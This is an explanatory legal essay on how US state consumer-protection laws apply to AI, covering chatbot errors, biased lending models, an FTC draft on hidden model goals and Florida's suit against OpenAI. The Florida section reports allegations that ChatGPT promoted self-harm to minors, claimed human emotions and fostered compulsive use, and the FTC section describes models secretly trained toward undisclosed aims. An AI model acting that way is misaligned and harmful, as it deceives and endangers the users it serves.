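# How far state laws against unfair and deceptive practices reach AI harms beyond false advertising

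## What the statutes prohibit, and three views of how far they reach

Every US state has a consumer-protection statute that bars deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also bar unfair ones. Lawyers call them UDAP statutes, short for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The state attorney general usually enforces them, and consumers can bring many of the same claims themselves.

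A company clearly violates these laws when it advertises that an AI system can do something it cannot. It is much less settled whether they also apply when a chatbot whose accuracy was never advertised gives a customer a false answer, a lender's model turns down one group of applicants more often than another, a product injures a child who used it as intended, or a developer runs a dangerous test on a model it has not yet sold to anyone. The answer depends on what "deceptive" and "unfair" mean, and the meaning of "unfair" varies by state.

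The model for the state laws is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 and in 1938 added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which it deliberately left general. The FTC could do little about trade inside a single state, so in 1967 it published a model state law with the Council of State Governments. By 1971, 36 states had passed laws based on that model, according to *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), a report from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In 1969 the FTC had proposed adding a provision that state courts should give its rules and the federal case law "due consideration and great weight". Some states adopted that provision and others did not, and much of today's argument over AI stems from that difference.

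In a typical case, the attorney general sues in civil court and asks for an injunction (an order to stop the practice), restitution to the consumers who lost money, and civil penalties. Most states allow penalties of between $1,000 and $50,000, according to *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center. Many statutes count each violation separately (California's allows up to $2,500 for each), so the total for a practice that affects a million users can be very large, even if a single penalty looks small beside an AI company's revenue. The state usually does not have to prove that the business meant any harm. Carter named only Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming as states that required proof of knowledge or intent in every enforcement action.

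### Deception, and two tests of unfairness

Federal Reserve guidance for banks lists three elements of deception: a representation, omission or practice misleads the consumer or is likely to; the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances; and the misleading point is material. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception defines a point as material if it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. Under the same statement, the FTC judges reasonableness from the standpoint of a particular group, such as children or the sick, if the practice affects or mainly targets that group. Because a practice need only be likely to mislead, the state does not have to produce a consumer who was actually misled.

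A practice can be unfair even if it involves no lie. Under the modern federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994 and allowed public policy to count as evidence, but not as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

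An older test comes from the FTC's 1964 rule on cigarette advertising. According to the FTC, its criteria were whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injures consumers, competitors or other businesses. The Supreme Court cited these criteria with apparent approval in 1972. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC moved away from them and made unjustified consumer injury the primary concern. Many states kept the older test. Wiggin and Dana's *Business Torts as Little FTC Act Claims*, a law firm's survey, counts sixteen that have adopted some version of it, and in some of them, including Connecticut and Illinois, a strong showing on one criterion can be enough to make a practice unfair.

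Suppose a gym charges $300 to cancel a membership, far more than its costs. It prints the fee in large type above the signature line, and the gym across the street charges nothing. The fee is probably not unfair under the three-part test, because any customer could have read it and joined the other gym. It might be unfair under the public-policy test, because the common law has long refused to enforce contract terms that punish instead of compensating, and a court could find the fee at odds with that policy. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it held that Spiegel, an Illinois mail-order firm, acted unfairly by suing out-of-state customers in Illinois over sums too small to justify the trip. The court relied more on an analogy with due process than on any measure of the customers' losses.

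### California's three branches

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each adjective is a separate ground of liability. Under the "unlawful" branch, a business practice that violates almost any other state or federal statute also violates the Unfair Competition Law and exposes the business to its remedies. The "fraudulent" branch is close to a ban on deception and covers practices that are likely to mislead members of the public. A plaintiff need not prove the intent that common-law fraud requires.

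"Unfair" has no fixed meaning. In *Cel-Tech* (1999) the California Supreme Court found the earlier definitions too amorphous. It held that in suits between competitors a practice is unfair only if it threatens a violation of antitrust law or harms competition in some comparable way. It left consumer cases open, and the state's appeal courts have since gone at least three ways:

- Some weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct.
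- Some make the plaintiff tie the claim to a policy that a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation already declares.
- Some apply the federal three-part test.

The Supreme Court noted the split in 2020 but did not resolve it. The choice of test could decide a case about a new kind of AI harm, because the balancing test lets a judge condemn a practice that no legislature has considered, while the second test requires the plaintiff to show that a legislature has considered it.

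### How the states differ

The most thorough count is Carter's survey, whose newest edition is now eight years old. In 2018 six states had no general ban on unfair or unconscionable practices: Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia. Oregon was a borderline seventh, since it bars "unconscionable tactics" but does not let consumers enforce the ban. At least Colorado and Minnesota have since added unfairness language, so the list is more useful as evidence of how uneven the statutes are than as a current count.

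Exemptions may matter more than definitions. Carter found that utilities were immune in 14 states and insurers in 21. Seven states exempted most lenders and creditors, and another 14 had gaps or ambiguities in their coverage of them. In Michigan and Rhode Island, court decisions had left almost no consumer transactions covered by the statute. Automated decisions in lending and insurance are among those that affect people's lives most. Where insurers are exempt, the attorney general may have no UDAP claim over an insurer's claims software, no matter how harsh its results. In 21 states, consumers also cannot sue under the statute for an intangible injury, such as an invasion of privacy.

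For nearly fifty years, New York's general statute covered only deception. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, added "unfair" and "abusive" practices with effect from February 17, 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The law was amended on March 27, and according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*, only the attorney general can now sue over unfair or abusive practices, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. New York defines "unfair" by the federal three-part test.

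The March amendment also narrowed the act by removing two provisions that bear on AI. The first would have counted substantial injury to people other than consumers. The second would have let the attorney general act even if the conduct was not "consumer-oriented", a requirement that New York courts had read into the older law. The December version would have been much more useful to an attorney general pursuing harm to bystanders.

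### The broad reading

People who think UDAP statutes already cover most AI harms point to the statutes' general wording, which legislatures chose because they expected sellers to keep inventing new tricks. Protect Borrowers (2026), an advocacy group, testified to legislators that the standards are flexible enough for "new and emergent consumer harms" without a separate law for each. Massachusetts's highest court said in 1983 that its statute was meant "to grow and change with the times". On this view, whether a practice is illegal does not depend on the technology used.

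Several attorneys general have taken this view in advisories. An advisory is an enforcer's opinion of what the law means and does not bind a court. The judge in the first contested case will interpret the statute independently.

They warn against much the same marketing practices, all of which are forms of false advertising. The *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, issued by the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General in April 2024, includes among misrepresentations untested claims that a system is as accurate as a human, free from bias or safe from malicious use. The Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* (2024) adds AI-written fake reviews and chatbots that pose as human. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories in January 2025, one for businesses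 generally and one for health care. According to *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the general advisory covers similar ground and warns companies against passing off human work as AI, or the reverse.

The advisories go further when they address how a system performs after the sale. Massachusetts calls it unfair or deceptive to supply a system that is "defective, unusable, or impractical for the purpose advertised", which still depends on an advertisement. But it says the same of a system unfit for the *ordinary* purposes of such systems, even if the seller promised nothing, and gives the example of one that works in testing but is not robust enough for the real world. The state has some legal basis for this, since its attorney general had already issued consumer-protection regulations that treat a breach of warranty as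 a violation. The advisory does not specify what the ordinary purpose of a general-purpose chatbot might be, or how often the chatbot can be wrong and still be fit.

Oregon has to take a different approach because, as Carter describes it, its statute is confined largely to specific prohibited acts. The guidance therefore ties each example to a numbered paragraph of the statute. One paragraph requires sellers to disclose known material defects. Under the guidance, a developer that knows or should know that its product "regularly generates false or misleading information" may violate this requirement by not telling buyers and users. Companies that use chatbots to talk to consumers may be liable for inaccurate information, and a developer may in some circumstances be liable to downstream consumers it never dealt with. The duty to disclose may be easy to satisfy, since a company that warns plainly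 of errors has gone some way towards meeting it.

California takes the widest view of liability for AI outputs. In Orrick's summary, using AI can be unfair if its negative effects outweigh its utility, or if the use offends public policy, is immoral or oppressive, or causes substantial injury. This combines the balancing test with the 1964 criteria and leaves out the stricter tests that some California courts apply. Suppliers may also be liable when they know, or should know, that others will use their AI to break the law. *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories*, a note from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the advisories as a sign that Bonta is willing to push the limits of existing law, which seems right about the meaning of "unfair".

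For automated decisions, the advisories rely mostly on other statutes. Massachusetts says that a violation of its anti-discrimination law may also be a UDAP violation. Oregon addresses biased decisions under its Equality Act and gives consumers a right under its privacy act to opt out of some profiling. California's general advisory cites civil-rights statutes, violations of which can also be challenged under the "unlawful" branch, and its health-care advisory warns against insurers using AI to override doctors' views when denying claims. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) applies the state's discrimination law, rather than a UDAP statute, to employers, landlords, lenders and others, including those that bought their tool from someone else. Its first footnote says it imposes no new requirements.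 The guidance supports the claim that existing law reaches AI, but it is little evidence of how far the word "unfair" reaches, though commentators often group it with the other three states' advisories.

### The narrow reading

On the other side, TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, objects less to applying consumer law to AI than to how inconsistently states might do it. Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a filing with the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, agree that consumer law should apply to AI as it does to any other technology. They also think that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, does not protect generative AI. By the count they cite, thirty states and the District of Columbia tell courts to interpret their statutes in line with Section 5, and twenty states do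 not. Only five of those twenty treat the federal case law as persuasive. A company that offers one model nationwide could face a different meaning of "unfair" in each of the other fifteen.

States probably differ more than that count suggests, because an instruction to follow the FTC leaves open which period's standards to apply. Florida's statute contains the "great weight" language, but the state's courts have long quoted the 1964 test that the FTC gave up.

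The second complaint is about fair notice. The FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. It must already have issued a rule that specifically defines the prohibited act, or have a prior order to enforce. Szóka and colleagues think so vague a standard requires this limit, and they would deny states civil penalties whenever the alleged violation is a novel AI practice. They want Congress to displace state consumer law for AI, let attorneys general enforce the federal standard in federal court, and require 30 days' notice to the FTC before each suit. They add that companies often settle quickly, even when a suit lacks legal merit, or change how they develop their technology. If so, an attorney general's legal theory can shape the industry even if no court has accepted it.

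The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *French Fries to Fossil Fuels* (2023) objects more broadly to suits that use UDAP statutes to settle questions of public policy, a trend it calls "burgeoning and alarming". On this view, UDAP statutes regulate dealings between sellers and buyers. A legislature setting general AI policy can hear from everyone affected and write a rule for the future, whereas a lawsuit makes the rule after the fact, at one defendant's expense.

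A federal appeals court has already rejected a related form of the fair-notice argument. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), it held that a hotel chain had adequate notice that poor data security could be unfair, although no rule said so, because the three-part test required the company to weigh likely harm against cost. The decision is a good answer to the view that an unfairness claim needs a specific rule behind it, but a weaker one to TechFreedom, since the FTC was not seeking civil penalties from Wyndham. It also helps states that use the three-part test more than those that still ask whether conduct is immoral or oppressive.

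### The supplement view

Others take a middle position. They want to keep the old statutes but doubt that they are enough. One of their worries is predictability. Critics of North Carolina's statute, which uses the older adjectives, complain that judges can seldom explain why a given adjective fits, so nobody can predict the next case. They propose borrowing the "not reasonably avoidable" requirement from federal law. They agree with TechFreedom about doctrine but do not join its call for Congress to displace the states.

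Officials tend to worry more about gaps. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the CFPB praised the broad standards but urged states to update them. It recommended banning "abusive" practices, meaning those that obscure a product's features or exploit an imbalance of power. It also recommended strengthening investigative powers, no longer requiring private plaintiffs to prove they lost money, specifically prohibiting data abuse, and extending consumer law to protect businesses. New York adopted the ban on abusive practices but, in its March amendment, backed away from protecting businesses. Even the attorneys general who wrote advisories do not treat them as a substitute for legislation. Oregon's attorney general, for example, notes in the state's guidance that the legislature might take up AI bills in its next session.

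Carter found that agencies in 28 states and the District of Columbia can issue rules that name particular practices as unfair or deceptive, so the legislature need not pass a new statute. A rule on undisclosed error rates, for example, would let companies know what was required before they faced a penalty, which would answer much of the fair-notice objection. Agencies in the other states lack this power, and some agencies that have it do not use it. When Carter wrote, Mississippi and the District of Columbia had never adopted a rule.

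## False answers and discriminatory decisions: can the output itself break the law?

An attorney general has the easiest case over an AI system's errors when the company has advertised how rarely they happen. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that an AI model generates. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company and called the figure "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

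The settlement lets Pieces keep advertising its accuracy, but the company must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was the agreement's "sole focus". It also called the deal "not a financial settlement", Healthcare Dive reported. No court ruled on whether the hallucination rate was false.

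Texas would not have had its main claim if Pieces had published no figure, even with the same errors in the patient summaries. Whether an attorney general can act on the errors themselves is a harder question.

### A wrong answer as deception

Consider two chatbots whose owners have never advertised them as accurate. The first belongs to a mortgage servicer, the company that collects a borrower's payments. A borrower asks how much to pay to bring the loan up to date, and the chatbot gives a figure $200 too low. The second is a general-purpose chatbot that answers a user's tax question by describing a deduction that does not exist.

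The first element of deception is a representation, and the servicer would have trouble denying that it made one. It has the chatbot answer customers who would otherwise reach an employee, and the false figure concerns the servicer's own product. Oregon's guidance takes the same view of companies that use chatbots to talk to consumers.

The tax answer is harder to treat as the developer's commercial claim, because the developer was not selling tax deductions. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that generally favors light regulation, argues in comments to the FTC that a chatbot's answers are an expressive product, much like search results. It would limit deception cases to what companies claim in their policies, advertising and other marketing. An attorney general could respond that the developer has implicitly claimed that the chatbot as a whole is reliable enough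 to use. The FTC took a similar position in a July 2026 draft policy statement. It asserted that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do accurately what users ask, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

Materiality depends on which of these representations the state relies on. The servicer's figure plainly affects what the borrower does about the loan. The tax answer may cost the user money and still not be material, because it may not affect any decision about a product. An implied claim of reliability is easily material, since few people would pay for a tool they knew was often wrong. But to prove that claim false, the state would need evidence of how often the chatbot errs, because one bad answer would show very little.

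Another question is whether the consumer's reliance was reasonable. Most developers warn users about errors, and ICLE collected the warnings. OpenAI states in its terms that outputs "may not always be accurate", and Google tells users not to rely on its Gemini chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice. ICLE infers that a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy. That is surely right, but a consumer who expects some errors can still mistake a particular wrong answer for a right one. Anthropic in effect concedes that users often cannot spot errors, since its terms warn of material inaccuracies in outputs "even if they appear accurate".

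*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliance may be reasonable despite a warning if the setting leads people to expect authoritative advice. It points to the spread of chatbots in tax preparation, health care and insurance. By this argument, a tax-preparation company would find the invented deduction harder to defend than the developer of a general chatbot would.

A disclaimer does not automatically cure a misleading message. Courts look at the net impression an advertisement or product leaves, including its layout and emphasis. In *FTC v. FleetCor* (2022), a federal district court found a fuel-card company liable for advertisements that promised savings on each gallon. The company pointed to its fine print, but the court said that "tiny, inscrutable print" did not cure the net impression. Gillis and colleagues think similar reasoning could apply to chatbots.

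The comparison with FleetCor works well for a warning that appears only in the terms of service, but less well for a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which users see in the interface. FleetCor had also made a definite promise that its fine print contradicted. An attorney general suing a developer that made no definite promise would have to show that the product's design and marketing created the impression of reliability. ICLE doubts that slogans are enough, and says the Grok chatbot's description of itself as "truth-seeking" is probably puffery, meaning a claim too vague for anyone to rely on.

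The FTC's draft would favor developers here. Under the draft, hallucinations that result from technological limits don't in themselves violate Section 5, although a company may still violate it by misstating how often they occur. Pieces fits that description. A state court that gives weight to the FTC's views might agree, but it would have some reason to hesitate, because a false answer can mislead a customer whether or not the company could have prevented it.

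### A wrong answer as an unfair practice

An unfairness claim does not require a representation, but it does require a substantial injury, and the FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes harm that is "trivial or merely speculative". A mortgage default or a wrong drug dose would qualify, but a wrong date in a history essay would not.

The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a tax rule can check the answer with the tax authority, but the borrower cannot easily check the servicer's figure, because the servicer keeps the account. ICLE adds that dissatisfied users can switch to a competing chatbot. That is true of general chatbots, but borrowers seldom choose their servicer.

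Whether a practice's benefits outweigh its harms depends on how a court describes the practice. If the practice is offering a chatbot, the benefits to everyone who gets useful answers will outweigh many errors. If the practice is letting a chatbot quote a balance without looking up the account, the company has saved a little money and its customers have gained almost nothing. Gillis and colleagues make the same point about lending algorithms, arguing that counting all the efficiency gains from an AI system would excuse a wide range of harmful practices. The narrower description seems better, because an injunction can require the company to add the account lookup without withdrawing the chatbot.

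ICLE also objects that treating false information as an injury would conflict with the First Amendment. That objection matters more for the general chatbot than for a business that misstates its own customers' balances. The servicer looks vulnerable to both deception and unfairness claims. The developer looks fairly safe if its warnings are prominent and its marketing is modest, at least in states that use the three-part test. In a state with the public-policy test, an attorney general might argue that a chatbot that gives medical advice offends the policy behind medical licensing. The attorney general might not have to show that users could not have checked the answer.

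### The Earnest settlement

When a lender's model refuses an application, the refusal makes no false claim, so an attorney general who objects to the pattern of refusals has to rely mainly on unfairness or on another statute. Massachusetts did both in July 2025, when it settled with the student lender Earnest Operations for $2.5 million. The state attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the allegations and the terms, cites the state's consumer-protection act throughout. For some practices it also relies on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending.

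| Practice | What the state alleged | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| College default rates | Until September 2017, the refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan-default rate at their college. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points. | ECOA and the state act |
| Immigration rule | Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. | ECOA and the state act |
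| Reasons for refusal | Staff picked reasons from a menu that sometimes lacked the real one. | ECOA and the state act |
| Staff discretion | Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, with no written policy on exceptions. | State act alone |
| Lack of testing | Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. | State act alone |

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group. The college variable is a typical example, since it does not refer to race. Massachusetts alleged that using it violated ECOA and therefore the state act. It alleged separately that the practice was unfair and deceptive in itself, so the state claim did not depend entirely on the federal one.

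The claim about refusal notices is the most conventional, because a lender that gives an applicant the wrong reason has made a false statement. Earnest's automated system sometimes produced no specific reason, so an employee had to supply one without being able to see why the model had turned the applicant down.

The allegation about testing goes furthest. Massachusetts claimed that deploying the models without reasonable safeguards, including tests for disparate impact, was unfair or deceptive under the state act alone. The state argued, in part, that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology and consumers reasonably expected the company to use it lawfully. If a court accepted this theory, a lender could break the law by failing to check a model, even if nobody proved the model discriminated.

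No court has had to decide this, because Earnest settled while denying the allegations. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists ending the college variable and the immigration rule among the terms. By the state's dates, however, Earnest had dropped the variable from its refinancing model almost eight years before the settlement and the rule two years before.

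The requirements for how Earnest runs its models will probably change the company more. Earnest must set up an internal oversight team, test its underwriting models every year, and test them again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of each model's training data and parameters, retain records of automated decisions for four years, and report regularly to the attorney general. In states whose UDAP statutes exempt lenders, an attorney general could not have used the statute to obtain any of these requirements.

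### Whether discrimination is "unfair"

The main federal precedent for treating discrimination as unfair is the FTC's 2022 case against Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships. The FTC alleged that Black and Latino buyers paid more for financing. According to Gillis and colleagues, the case was the first enforcement action to challenge discrimination under the FTC's unfairness authority.

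The argument follows the three-part test. Paying more for a loan is a substantial injury. Buyers cannot avoid it, because they cannot change their race and usually cannot tell that they are being charged more. It is also hard to name a benefit to consumers or competition that would justify it. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas applied this reasoning to AI in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the FTC could use unfairness to get past limits in discrimination law, for example by acting against the company that sold a biased tool as well as the business that used it.

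Commissioner Noah Phillips, dissenting in *Passport*, argued that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute and pointed out that its text contains no disparate-impact doctrine. This objection is serious because Congress wrote separate discrimination laws that specify which groups they protect and which transactions they cover, and a broad reading of "unfair" could make those limits meaningless.

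The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) met similar resistance. In 2022 it announced it would pursue discrimination as an unfair practice even where fair-lending laws might not apply, and wrote this position into its manual for examiners. A federal court vacated that part of the manual in 2023, and the bureau abandoned its appeal in 2025.

*Passport* ended in a settlement, so it shows what the FTC was willing to allege but little about what a court would accept. The ruling on the manual is a real defeat for the theory, but it concerned the powers Congress had given a federal agency. A state court interpreting its own consumer statute does not have to follow it. Phillips's textual argument is more likely to persuade courts in states whose statutes closely track Section 5.

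Massachusetts avoided part of this dispute by relying on ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never ruled that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. In credit, as Gillis and colleagues explain, the doctrine rests on agency regulation and lower-court decisions, and an executive order in April 2025 denounced it. If federal regulators withdrew the doctrine, a state claim that depended on an ECOA violation would weaken too. An independent unfairness claim would not have that problem.

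### How the two doctrines judge the same model

A lender may also face different requirements under an independent unfairness claim. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first shows an unequal outcome. The lender can then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. Unfairness has no separate step for alternatives, but Gillis and colleagues interpret its cost-benefit test as comparing the lender's model with others it could have used.

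They ran the comparison on three public datasets. One contains 1994 census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, another classifies German borrowers as good or bad credit risks, and the third contains mortgage decisions from the Boston area. For each dataset they trained models of five common types, some with techniques that reduce bias, and discarded the least accurate. That left between 250 and 464 models per dataset. They measured each model's accuracy and how much its rate of favorable predictions differed between men and women in the German data, and between white and non-white people in the other two.

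Suppose an alternative model loses *a* percentage points of accuracy compared with the lender's model and narrows the gap by *g* points. For disparate impact, the researchers set a limit on lost accuracy:

*a* ≤ *t*, where the tolerance *t* goes up to 2 points.

For unfairness, they required the gain in equality to be large enough to pay for the lost accuracy:

*g* ≥ *k* × *a*, where *k* ranges from 1 to 4.

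In a hypothetical example, a lender's model is right 80% of the time and has an approval gap of 15 points. An alternative is right 77% of the time and has a gap of 5 points, so it loses 3 points of accuracy and narrows the gap by 10. The alternative fails a disparate-impact test that tolerates a loss of only 2 points of accuracy. It passes an unfairness test that requires the gap to narrow by two points for each point of accuracy lost, or 6 points here. It would fail if the test required four points for each point lost, or 12 points.

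In the experiments, the unfairness and disparate-impact tests disagreed in both directions. On the German data, one alternative passed every version of the unfairness test but failed every version of the disparate-impact test. On the census data, another stayed within 1 point of the original model's accuracy but narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points. It passed the disparate-impact test under the more lenient limits but failed every version of the unfairness test. A lender that considers only alternatives close to the original model's accuracy could therefore miss a model that an attorney general would say it should have used.

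These results depend on how the researchers translated the law into numbers, and they do not claim that their translation is the correct one. They counted predictive accuracy as the only benefit, leaving out others such as lower prices or wider access to credit. Only the mortgage data record actual lending decisions. Still, the exercise shows that existing guidance does not settle how many points of equality a point of accuracy is worth. If an attorney general chose that ratio after the fact, a lender facing civil penalties could reasonably complain that it lacked fair notice.

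### The federal claim that correcting for bias is deceptive

The Trump administration believes that a company may be deceiving users if it adjusts an AI system to produce more equal results. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The order used Colorado's AI law as its example.

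The FTC responded with the draft policy statement that also exempts ordinary hallucinations, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It voted 2-0 to publish the draft and took comments until July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only be guidance, and ICLE expects courts to give it little deference.

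According to the draft, users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a developer that secretly trains it to pursue another goal misleads them. The FTC's example is a model trained to alter factual answers to correct "historical injustices". A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, but not by showing that it was following a state law.

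On preemption, the FTC acknowledges that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. The law firm Spencer Fane identifies Colorado's revised act, S.B. 26-189, as the main target. The FTC worries that developers could be liable under the act when their customers discriminate, and might quietly alter outputs to reduce that risk.

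The argument's weak point is the step from "might" to "requires", because a developer could comply with Colorado's law and tell its users what it had changed. ICLE shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules but knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with Section 5. It also notes that the Supreme Court decision the FTC relies on concerned natural gas, where Congress had set up a comprehensive federal scheme. By contrast, Congress has generally let the FTC Act and state consumer laws operate side by side. Arnold & Porter suggest a stronger argument for the FTC, which is that laws like Colorado's may obstruct Section 5 by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC would still have to show that this had happened in a particular case.

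Other comments were divided. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues goals they would not expect, but thought parts of the draft departed significantly from the FTC's usual analysis. Sayyed had also worked on TechFreedom's 2025 filing against inconsistent state enforcement. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft.

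Pursuing "equity" does not always reduce accuracy, though the draft also assumes that it must. In the mortgage data, Gillis and colleagues found an alternative model that was more accurate and more equal, although they had deliberately started from one that left room for improvement.

Ordinary deception law can deal with companies that hide a real trade-off between accuracy and narrower gaps between groups. A lender that knowingly gives up 3 points of accuracy to narrow its approval gap deceives nobody, unless it has promised applicants something different. But a vendor that makes the same trade-off without saying so and sells the model as the most accurate available has misled the lender. It is less clear what a developer would have to disclose under the FTC's approach. Arnold & Porter doubts, for instance, whether a developer could simply state that its outputs comply with antidiscrimination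 law.

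## Harm to minors from chatbots: can product design be an unfair practice?

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Part of the case is about advertising, but much of the rest is about how OpenAI built the chatbot and who it allows to use it. Florida argues that these choices are unfair regardless of what OpenAI said about them. If a court agrees, attorneys general could use consumer-protection law to make a company check its users' ages or remove features that keep children talking to a chatbot.

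Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rely on the state's UDAP statute, and the others on negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida's definition of "trade or commerce" includes providing a service "by sale, rental, or otherwise", so the statute probably covers children who use the free version.

### Florida's four UDAP counts

The first count alleges unfairness and lists ten practices, which fall into three types.

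| Type | Practices Florida lists |
|---|---|
| Design | No adequate age check; no age check at all; easy access for children without parental consent; harmful information within easy reach; features that promote compulsive use; inadequate safety testing |
| Failure to warn | No warning of ChatGPT's dangers |
| False statement | Promoting self-harm while misrepresenting safety; working unreliably while misrepresenting reliability; posing as something with human emotions |

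The six design practices would remain in the case even if OpenAI had never advertised. The self-harm item could count as either a design practice or a misrepresentation. Florida lists the practices twice in this count, first as unfair and then as offending public policy, and the second list omits the words about misrepresenting safety. Without those words, Florida is accusing OpenAI of offering a dangerous product at all, rather than of misleading people about it.

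In its second count, Florida alleges that the same practices are unconscionable. This looks like the weakest of the four counts. Under the case law that Florida cites, the state must show both that one side had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favor the other side. Florida has a fair argument about choice, since a child can hardly negotiate ChatGPT's terms of use. But it doesn't identify an unreasonable term. It points to misleading safety claims and missing safety features, which the other counts already cover.

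The third count, for deception, is mostly conventional. Florida cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the company knew about the dangers and misrepresented its safety testing. More unusually, it treats ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language as a false claim to human characteristics. That argument is weak for adults, most of whom know what a chatbot is, but when a practice targets children, deception law can judge it from a child's standpoint.

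The fourth count relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires an online service to notify parents and get their consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or the company actually knows that the user is a child. Violating another law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates Florida's UDAP statute, so the state can use COPPA's rules without suing under COPPA.

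Florida alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as someone types, before the user has an account. Florida may struggle to prove actual knowledge, because it relies partly on widespread reporting that young children use ChatGPT, which doesn't show that OpenAI knew a particular user was under 13. Even a complete victory on this count would protect children's data more than their safety, and it wouldn't help users who are 13 or older.

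Each willful violation of the Florida statute carries a penalty of up to $10,000. A violation can be willful even if the company didn't know its conduct was unfair or deceptive, as long as it should have known. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If the court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

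### Applying the three-part test to a 13-year-old

*State AGs and Consumer Protection* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach. A 13-year-old girl asks a chatbot for fashion advice, then relationship advice, and eventually relies on it for help with her mental health. Suppose she uses the free version of ChatGPT and ends up harming herself.

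Physical harm is clearly a substantial injury. The injury would be less clear if the girl only became lonely or attached to the chatbot. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, unwarranted risks to health and safety count, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. Florida would therefore do better to prove lost sleep, failing grades or a dependency that a doctor could diagnose.

Florida's evidence for these less visible injuries is uneven. It cites a Drexel University study of teenagers' posts on Reddit, which found all six components of behavioral addiction. But teenagers who post about their own overuse are not typical users, and the study was about companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Florida also cites a four-week MIT Media Lab trial in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less, but this may be because lonely people used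 it more.

The next question is whether the girl or her parents could reasonably have avoided the injury. She may not realize that the chatbot agrees with her because of how OpenAI trained it. Her parents could take away her phone, but Florida argues that they have little way of knowing they should. It alleges that the free version has no age check, that OpenAI's parental controls work only if the family links its accounts, and that parents cannot see what their child has told the chatbot. OpenAI denies the claims and points to age-prediction tools, tighter restrictions for minors and parental monitoring, according to RTTNews' *Florida takes legal action against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Whether the family could reasonably have avoided the injury will depend more on how well those safeguards work than on whether they exist.

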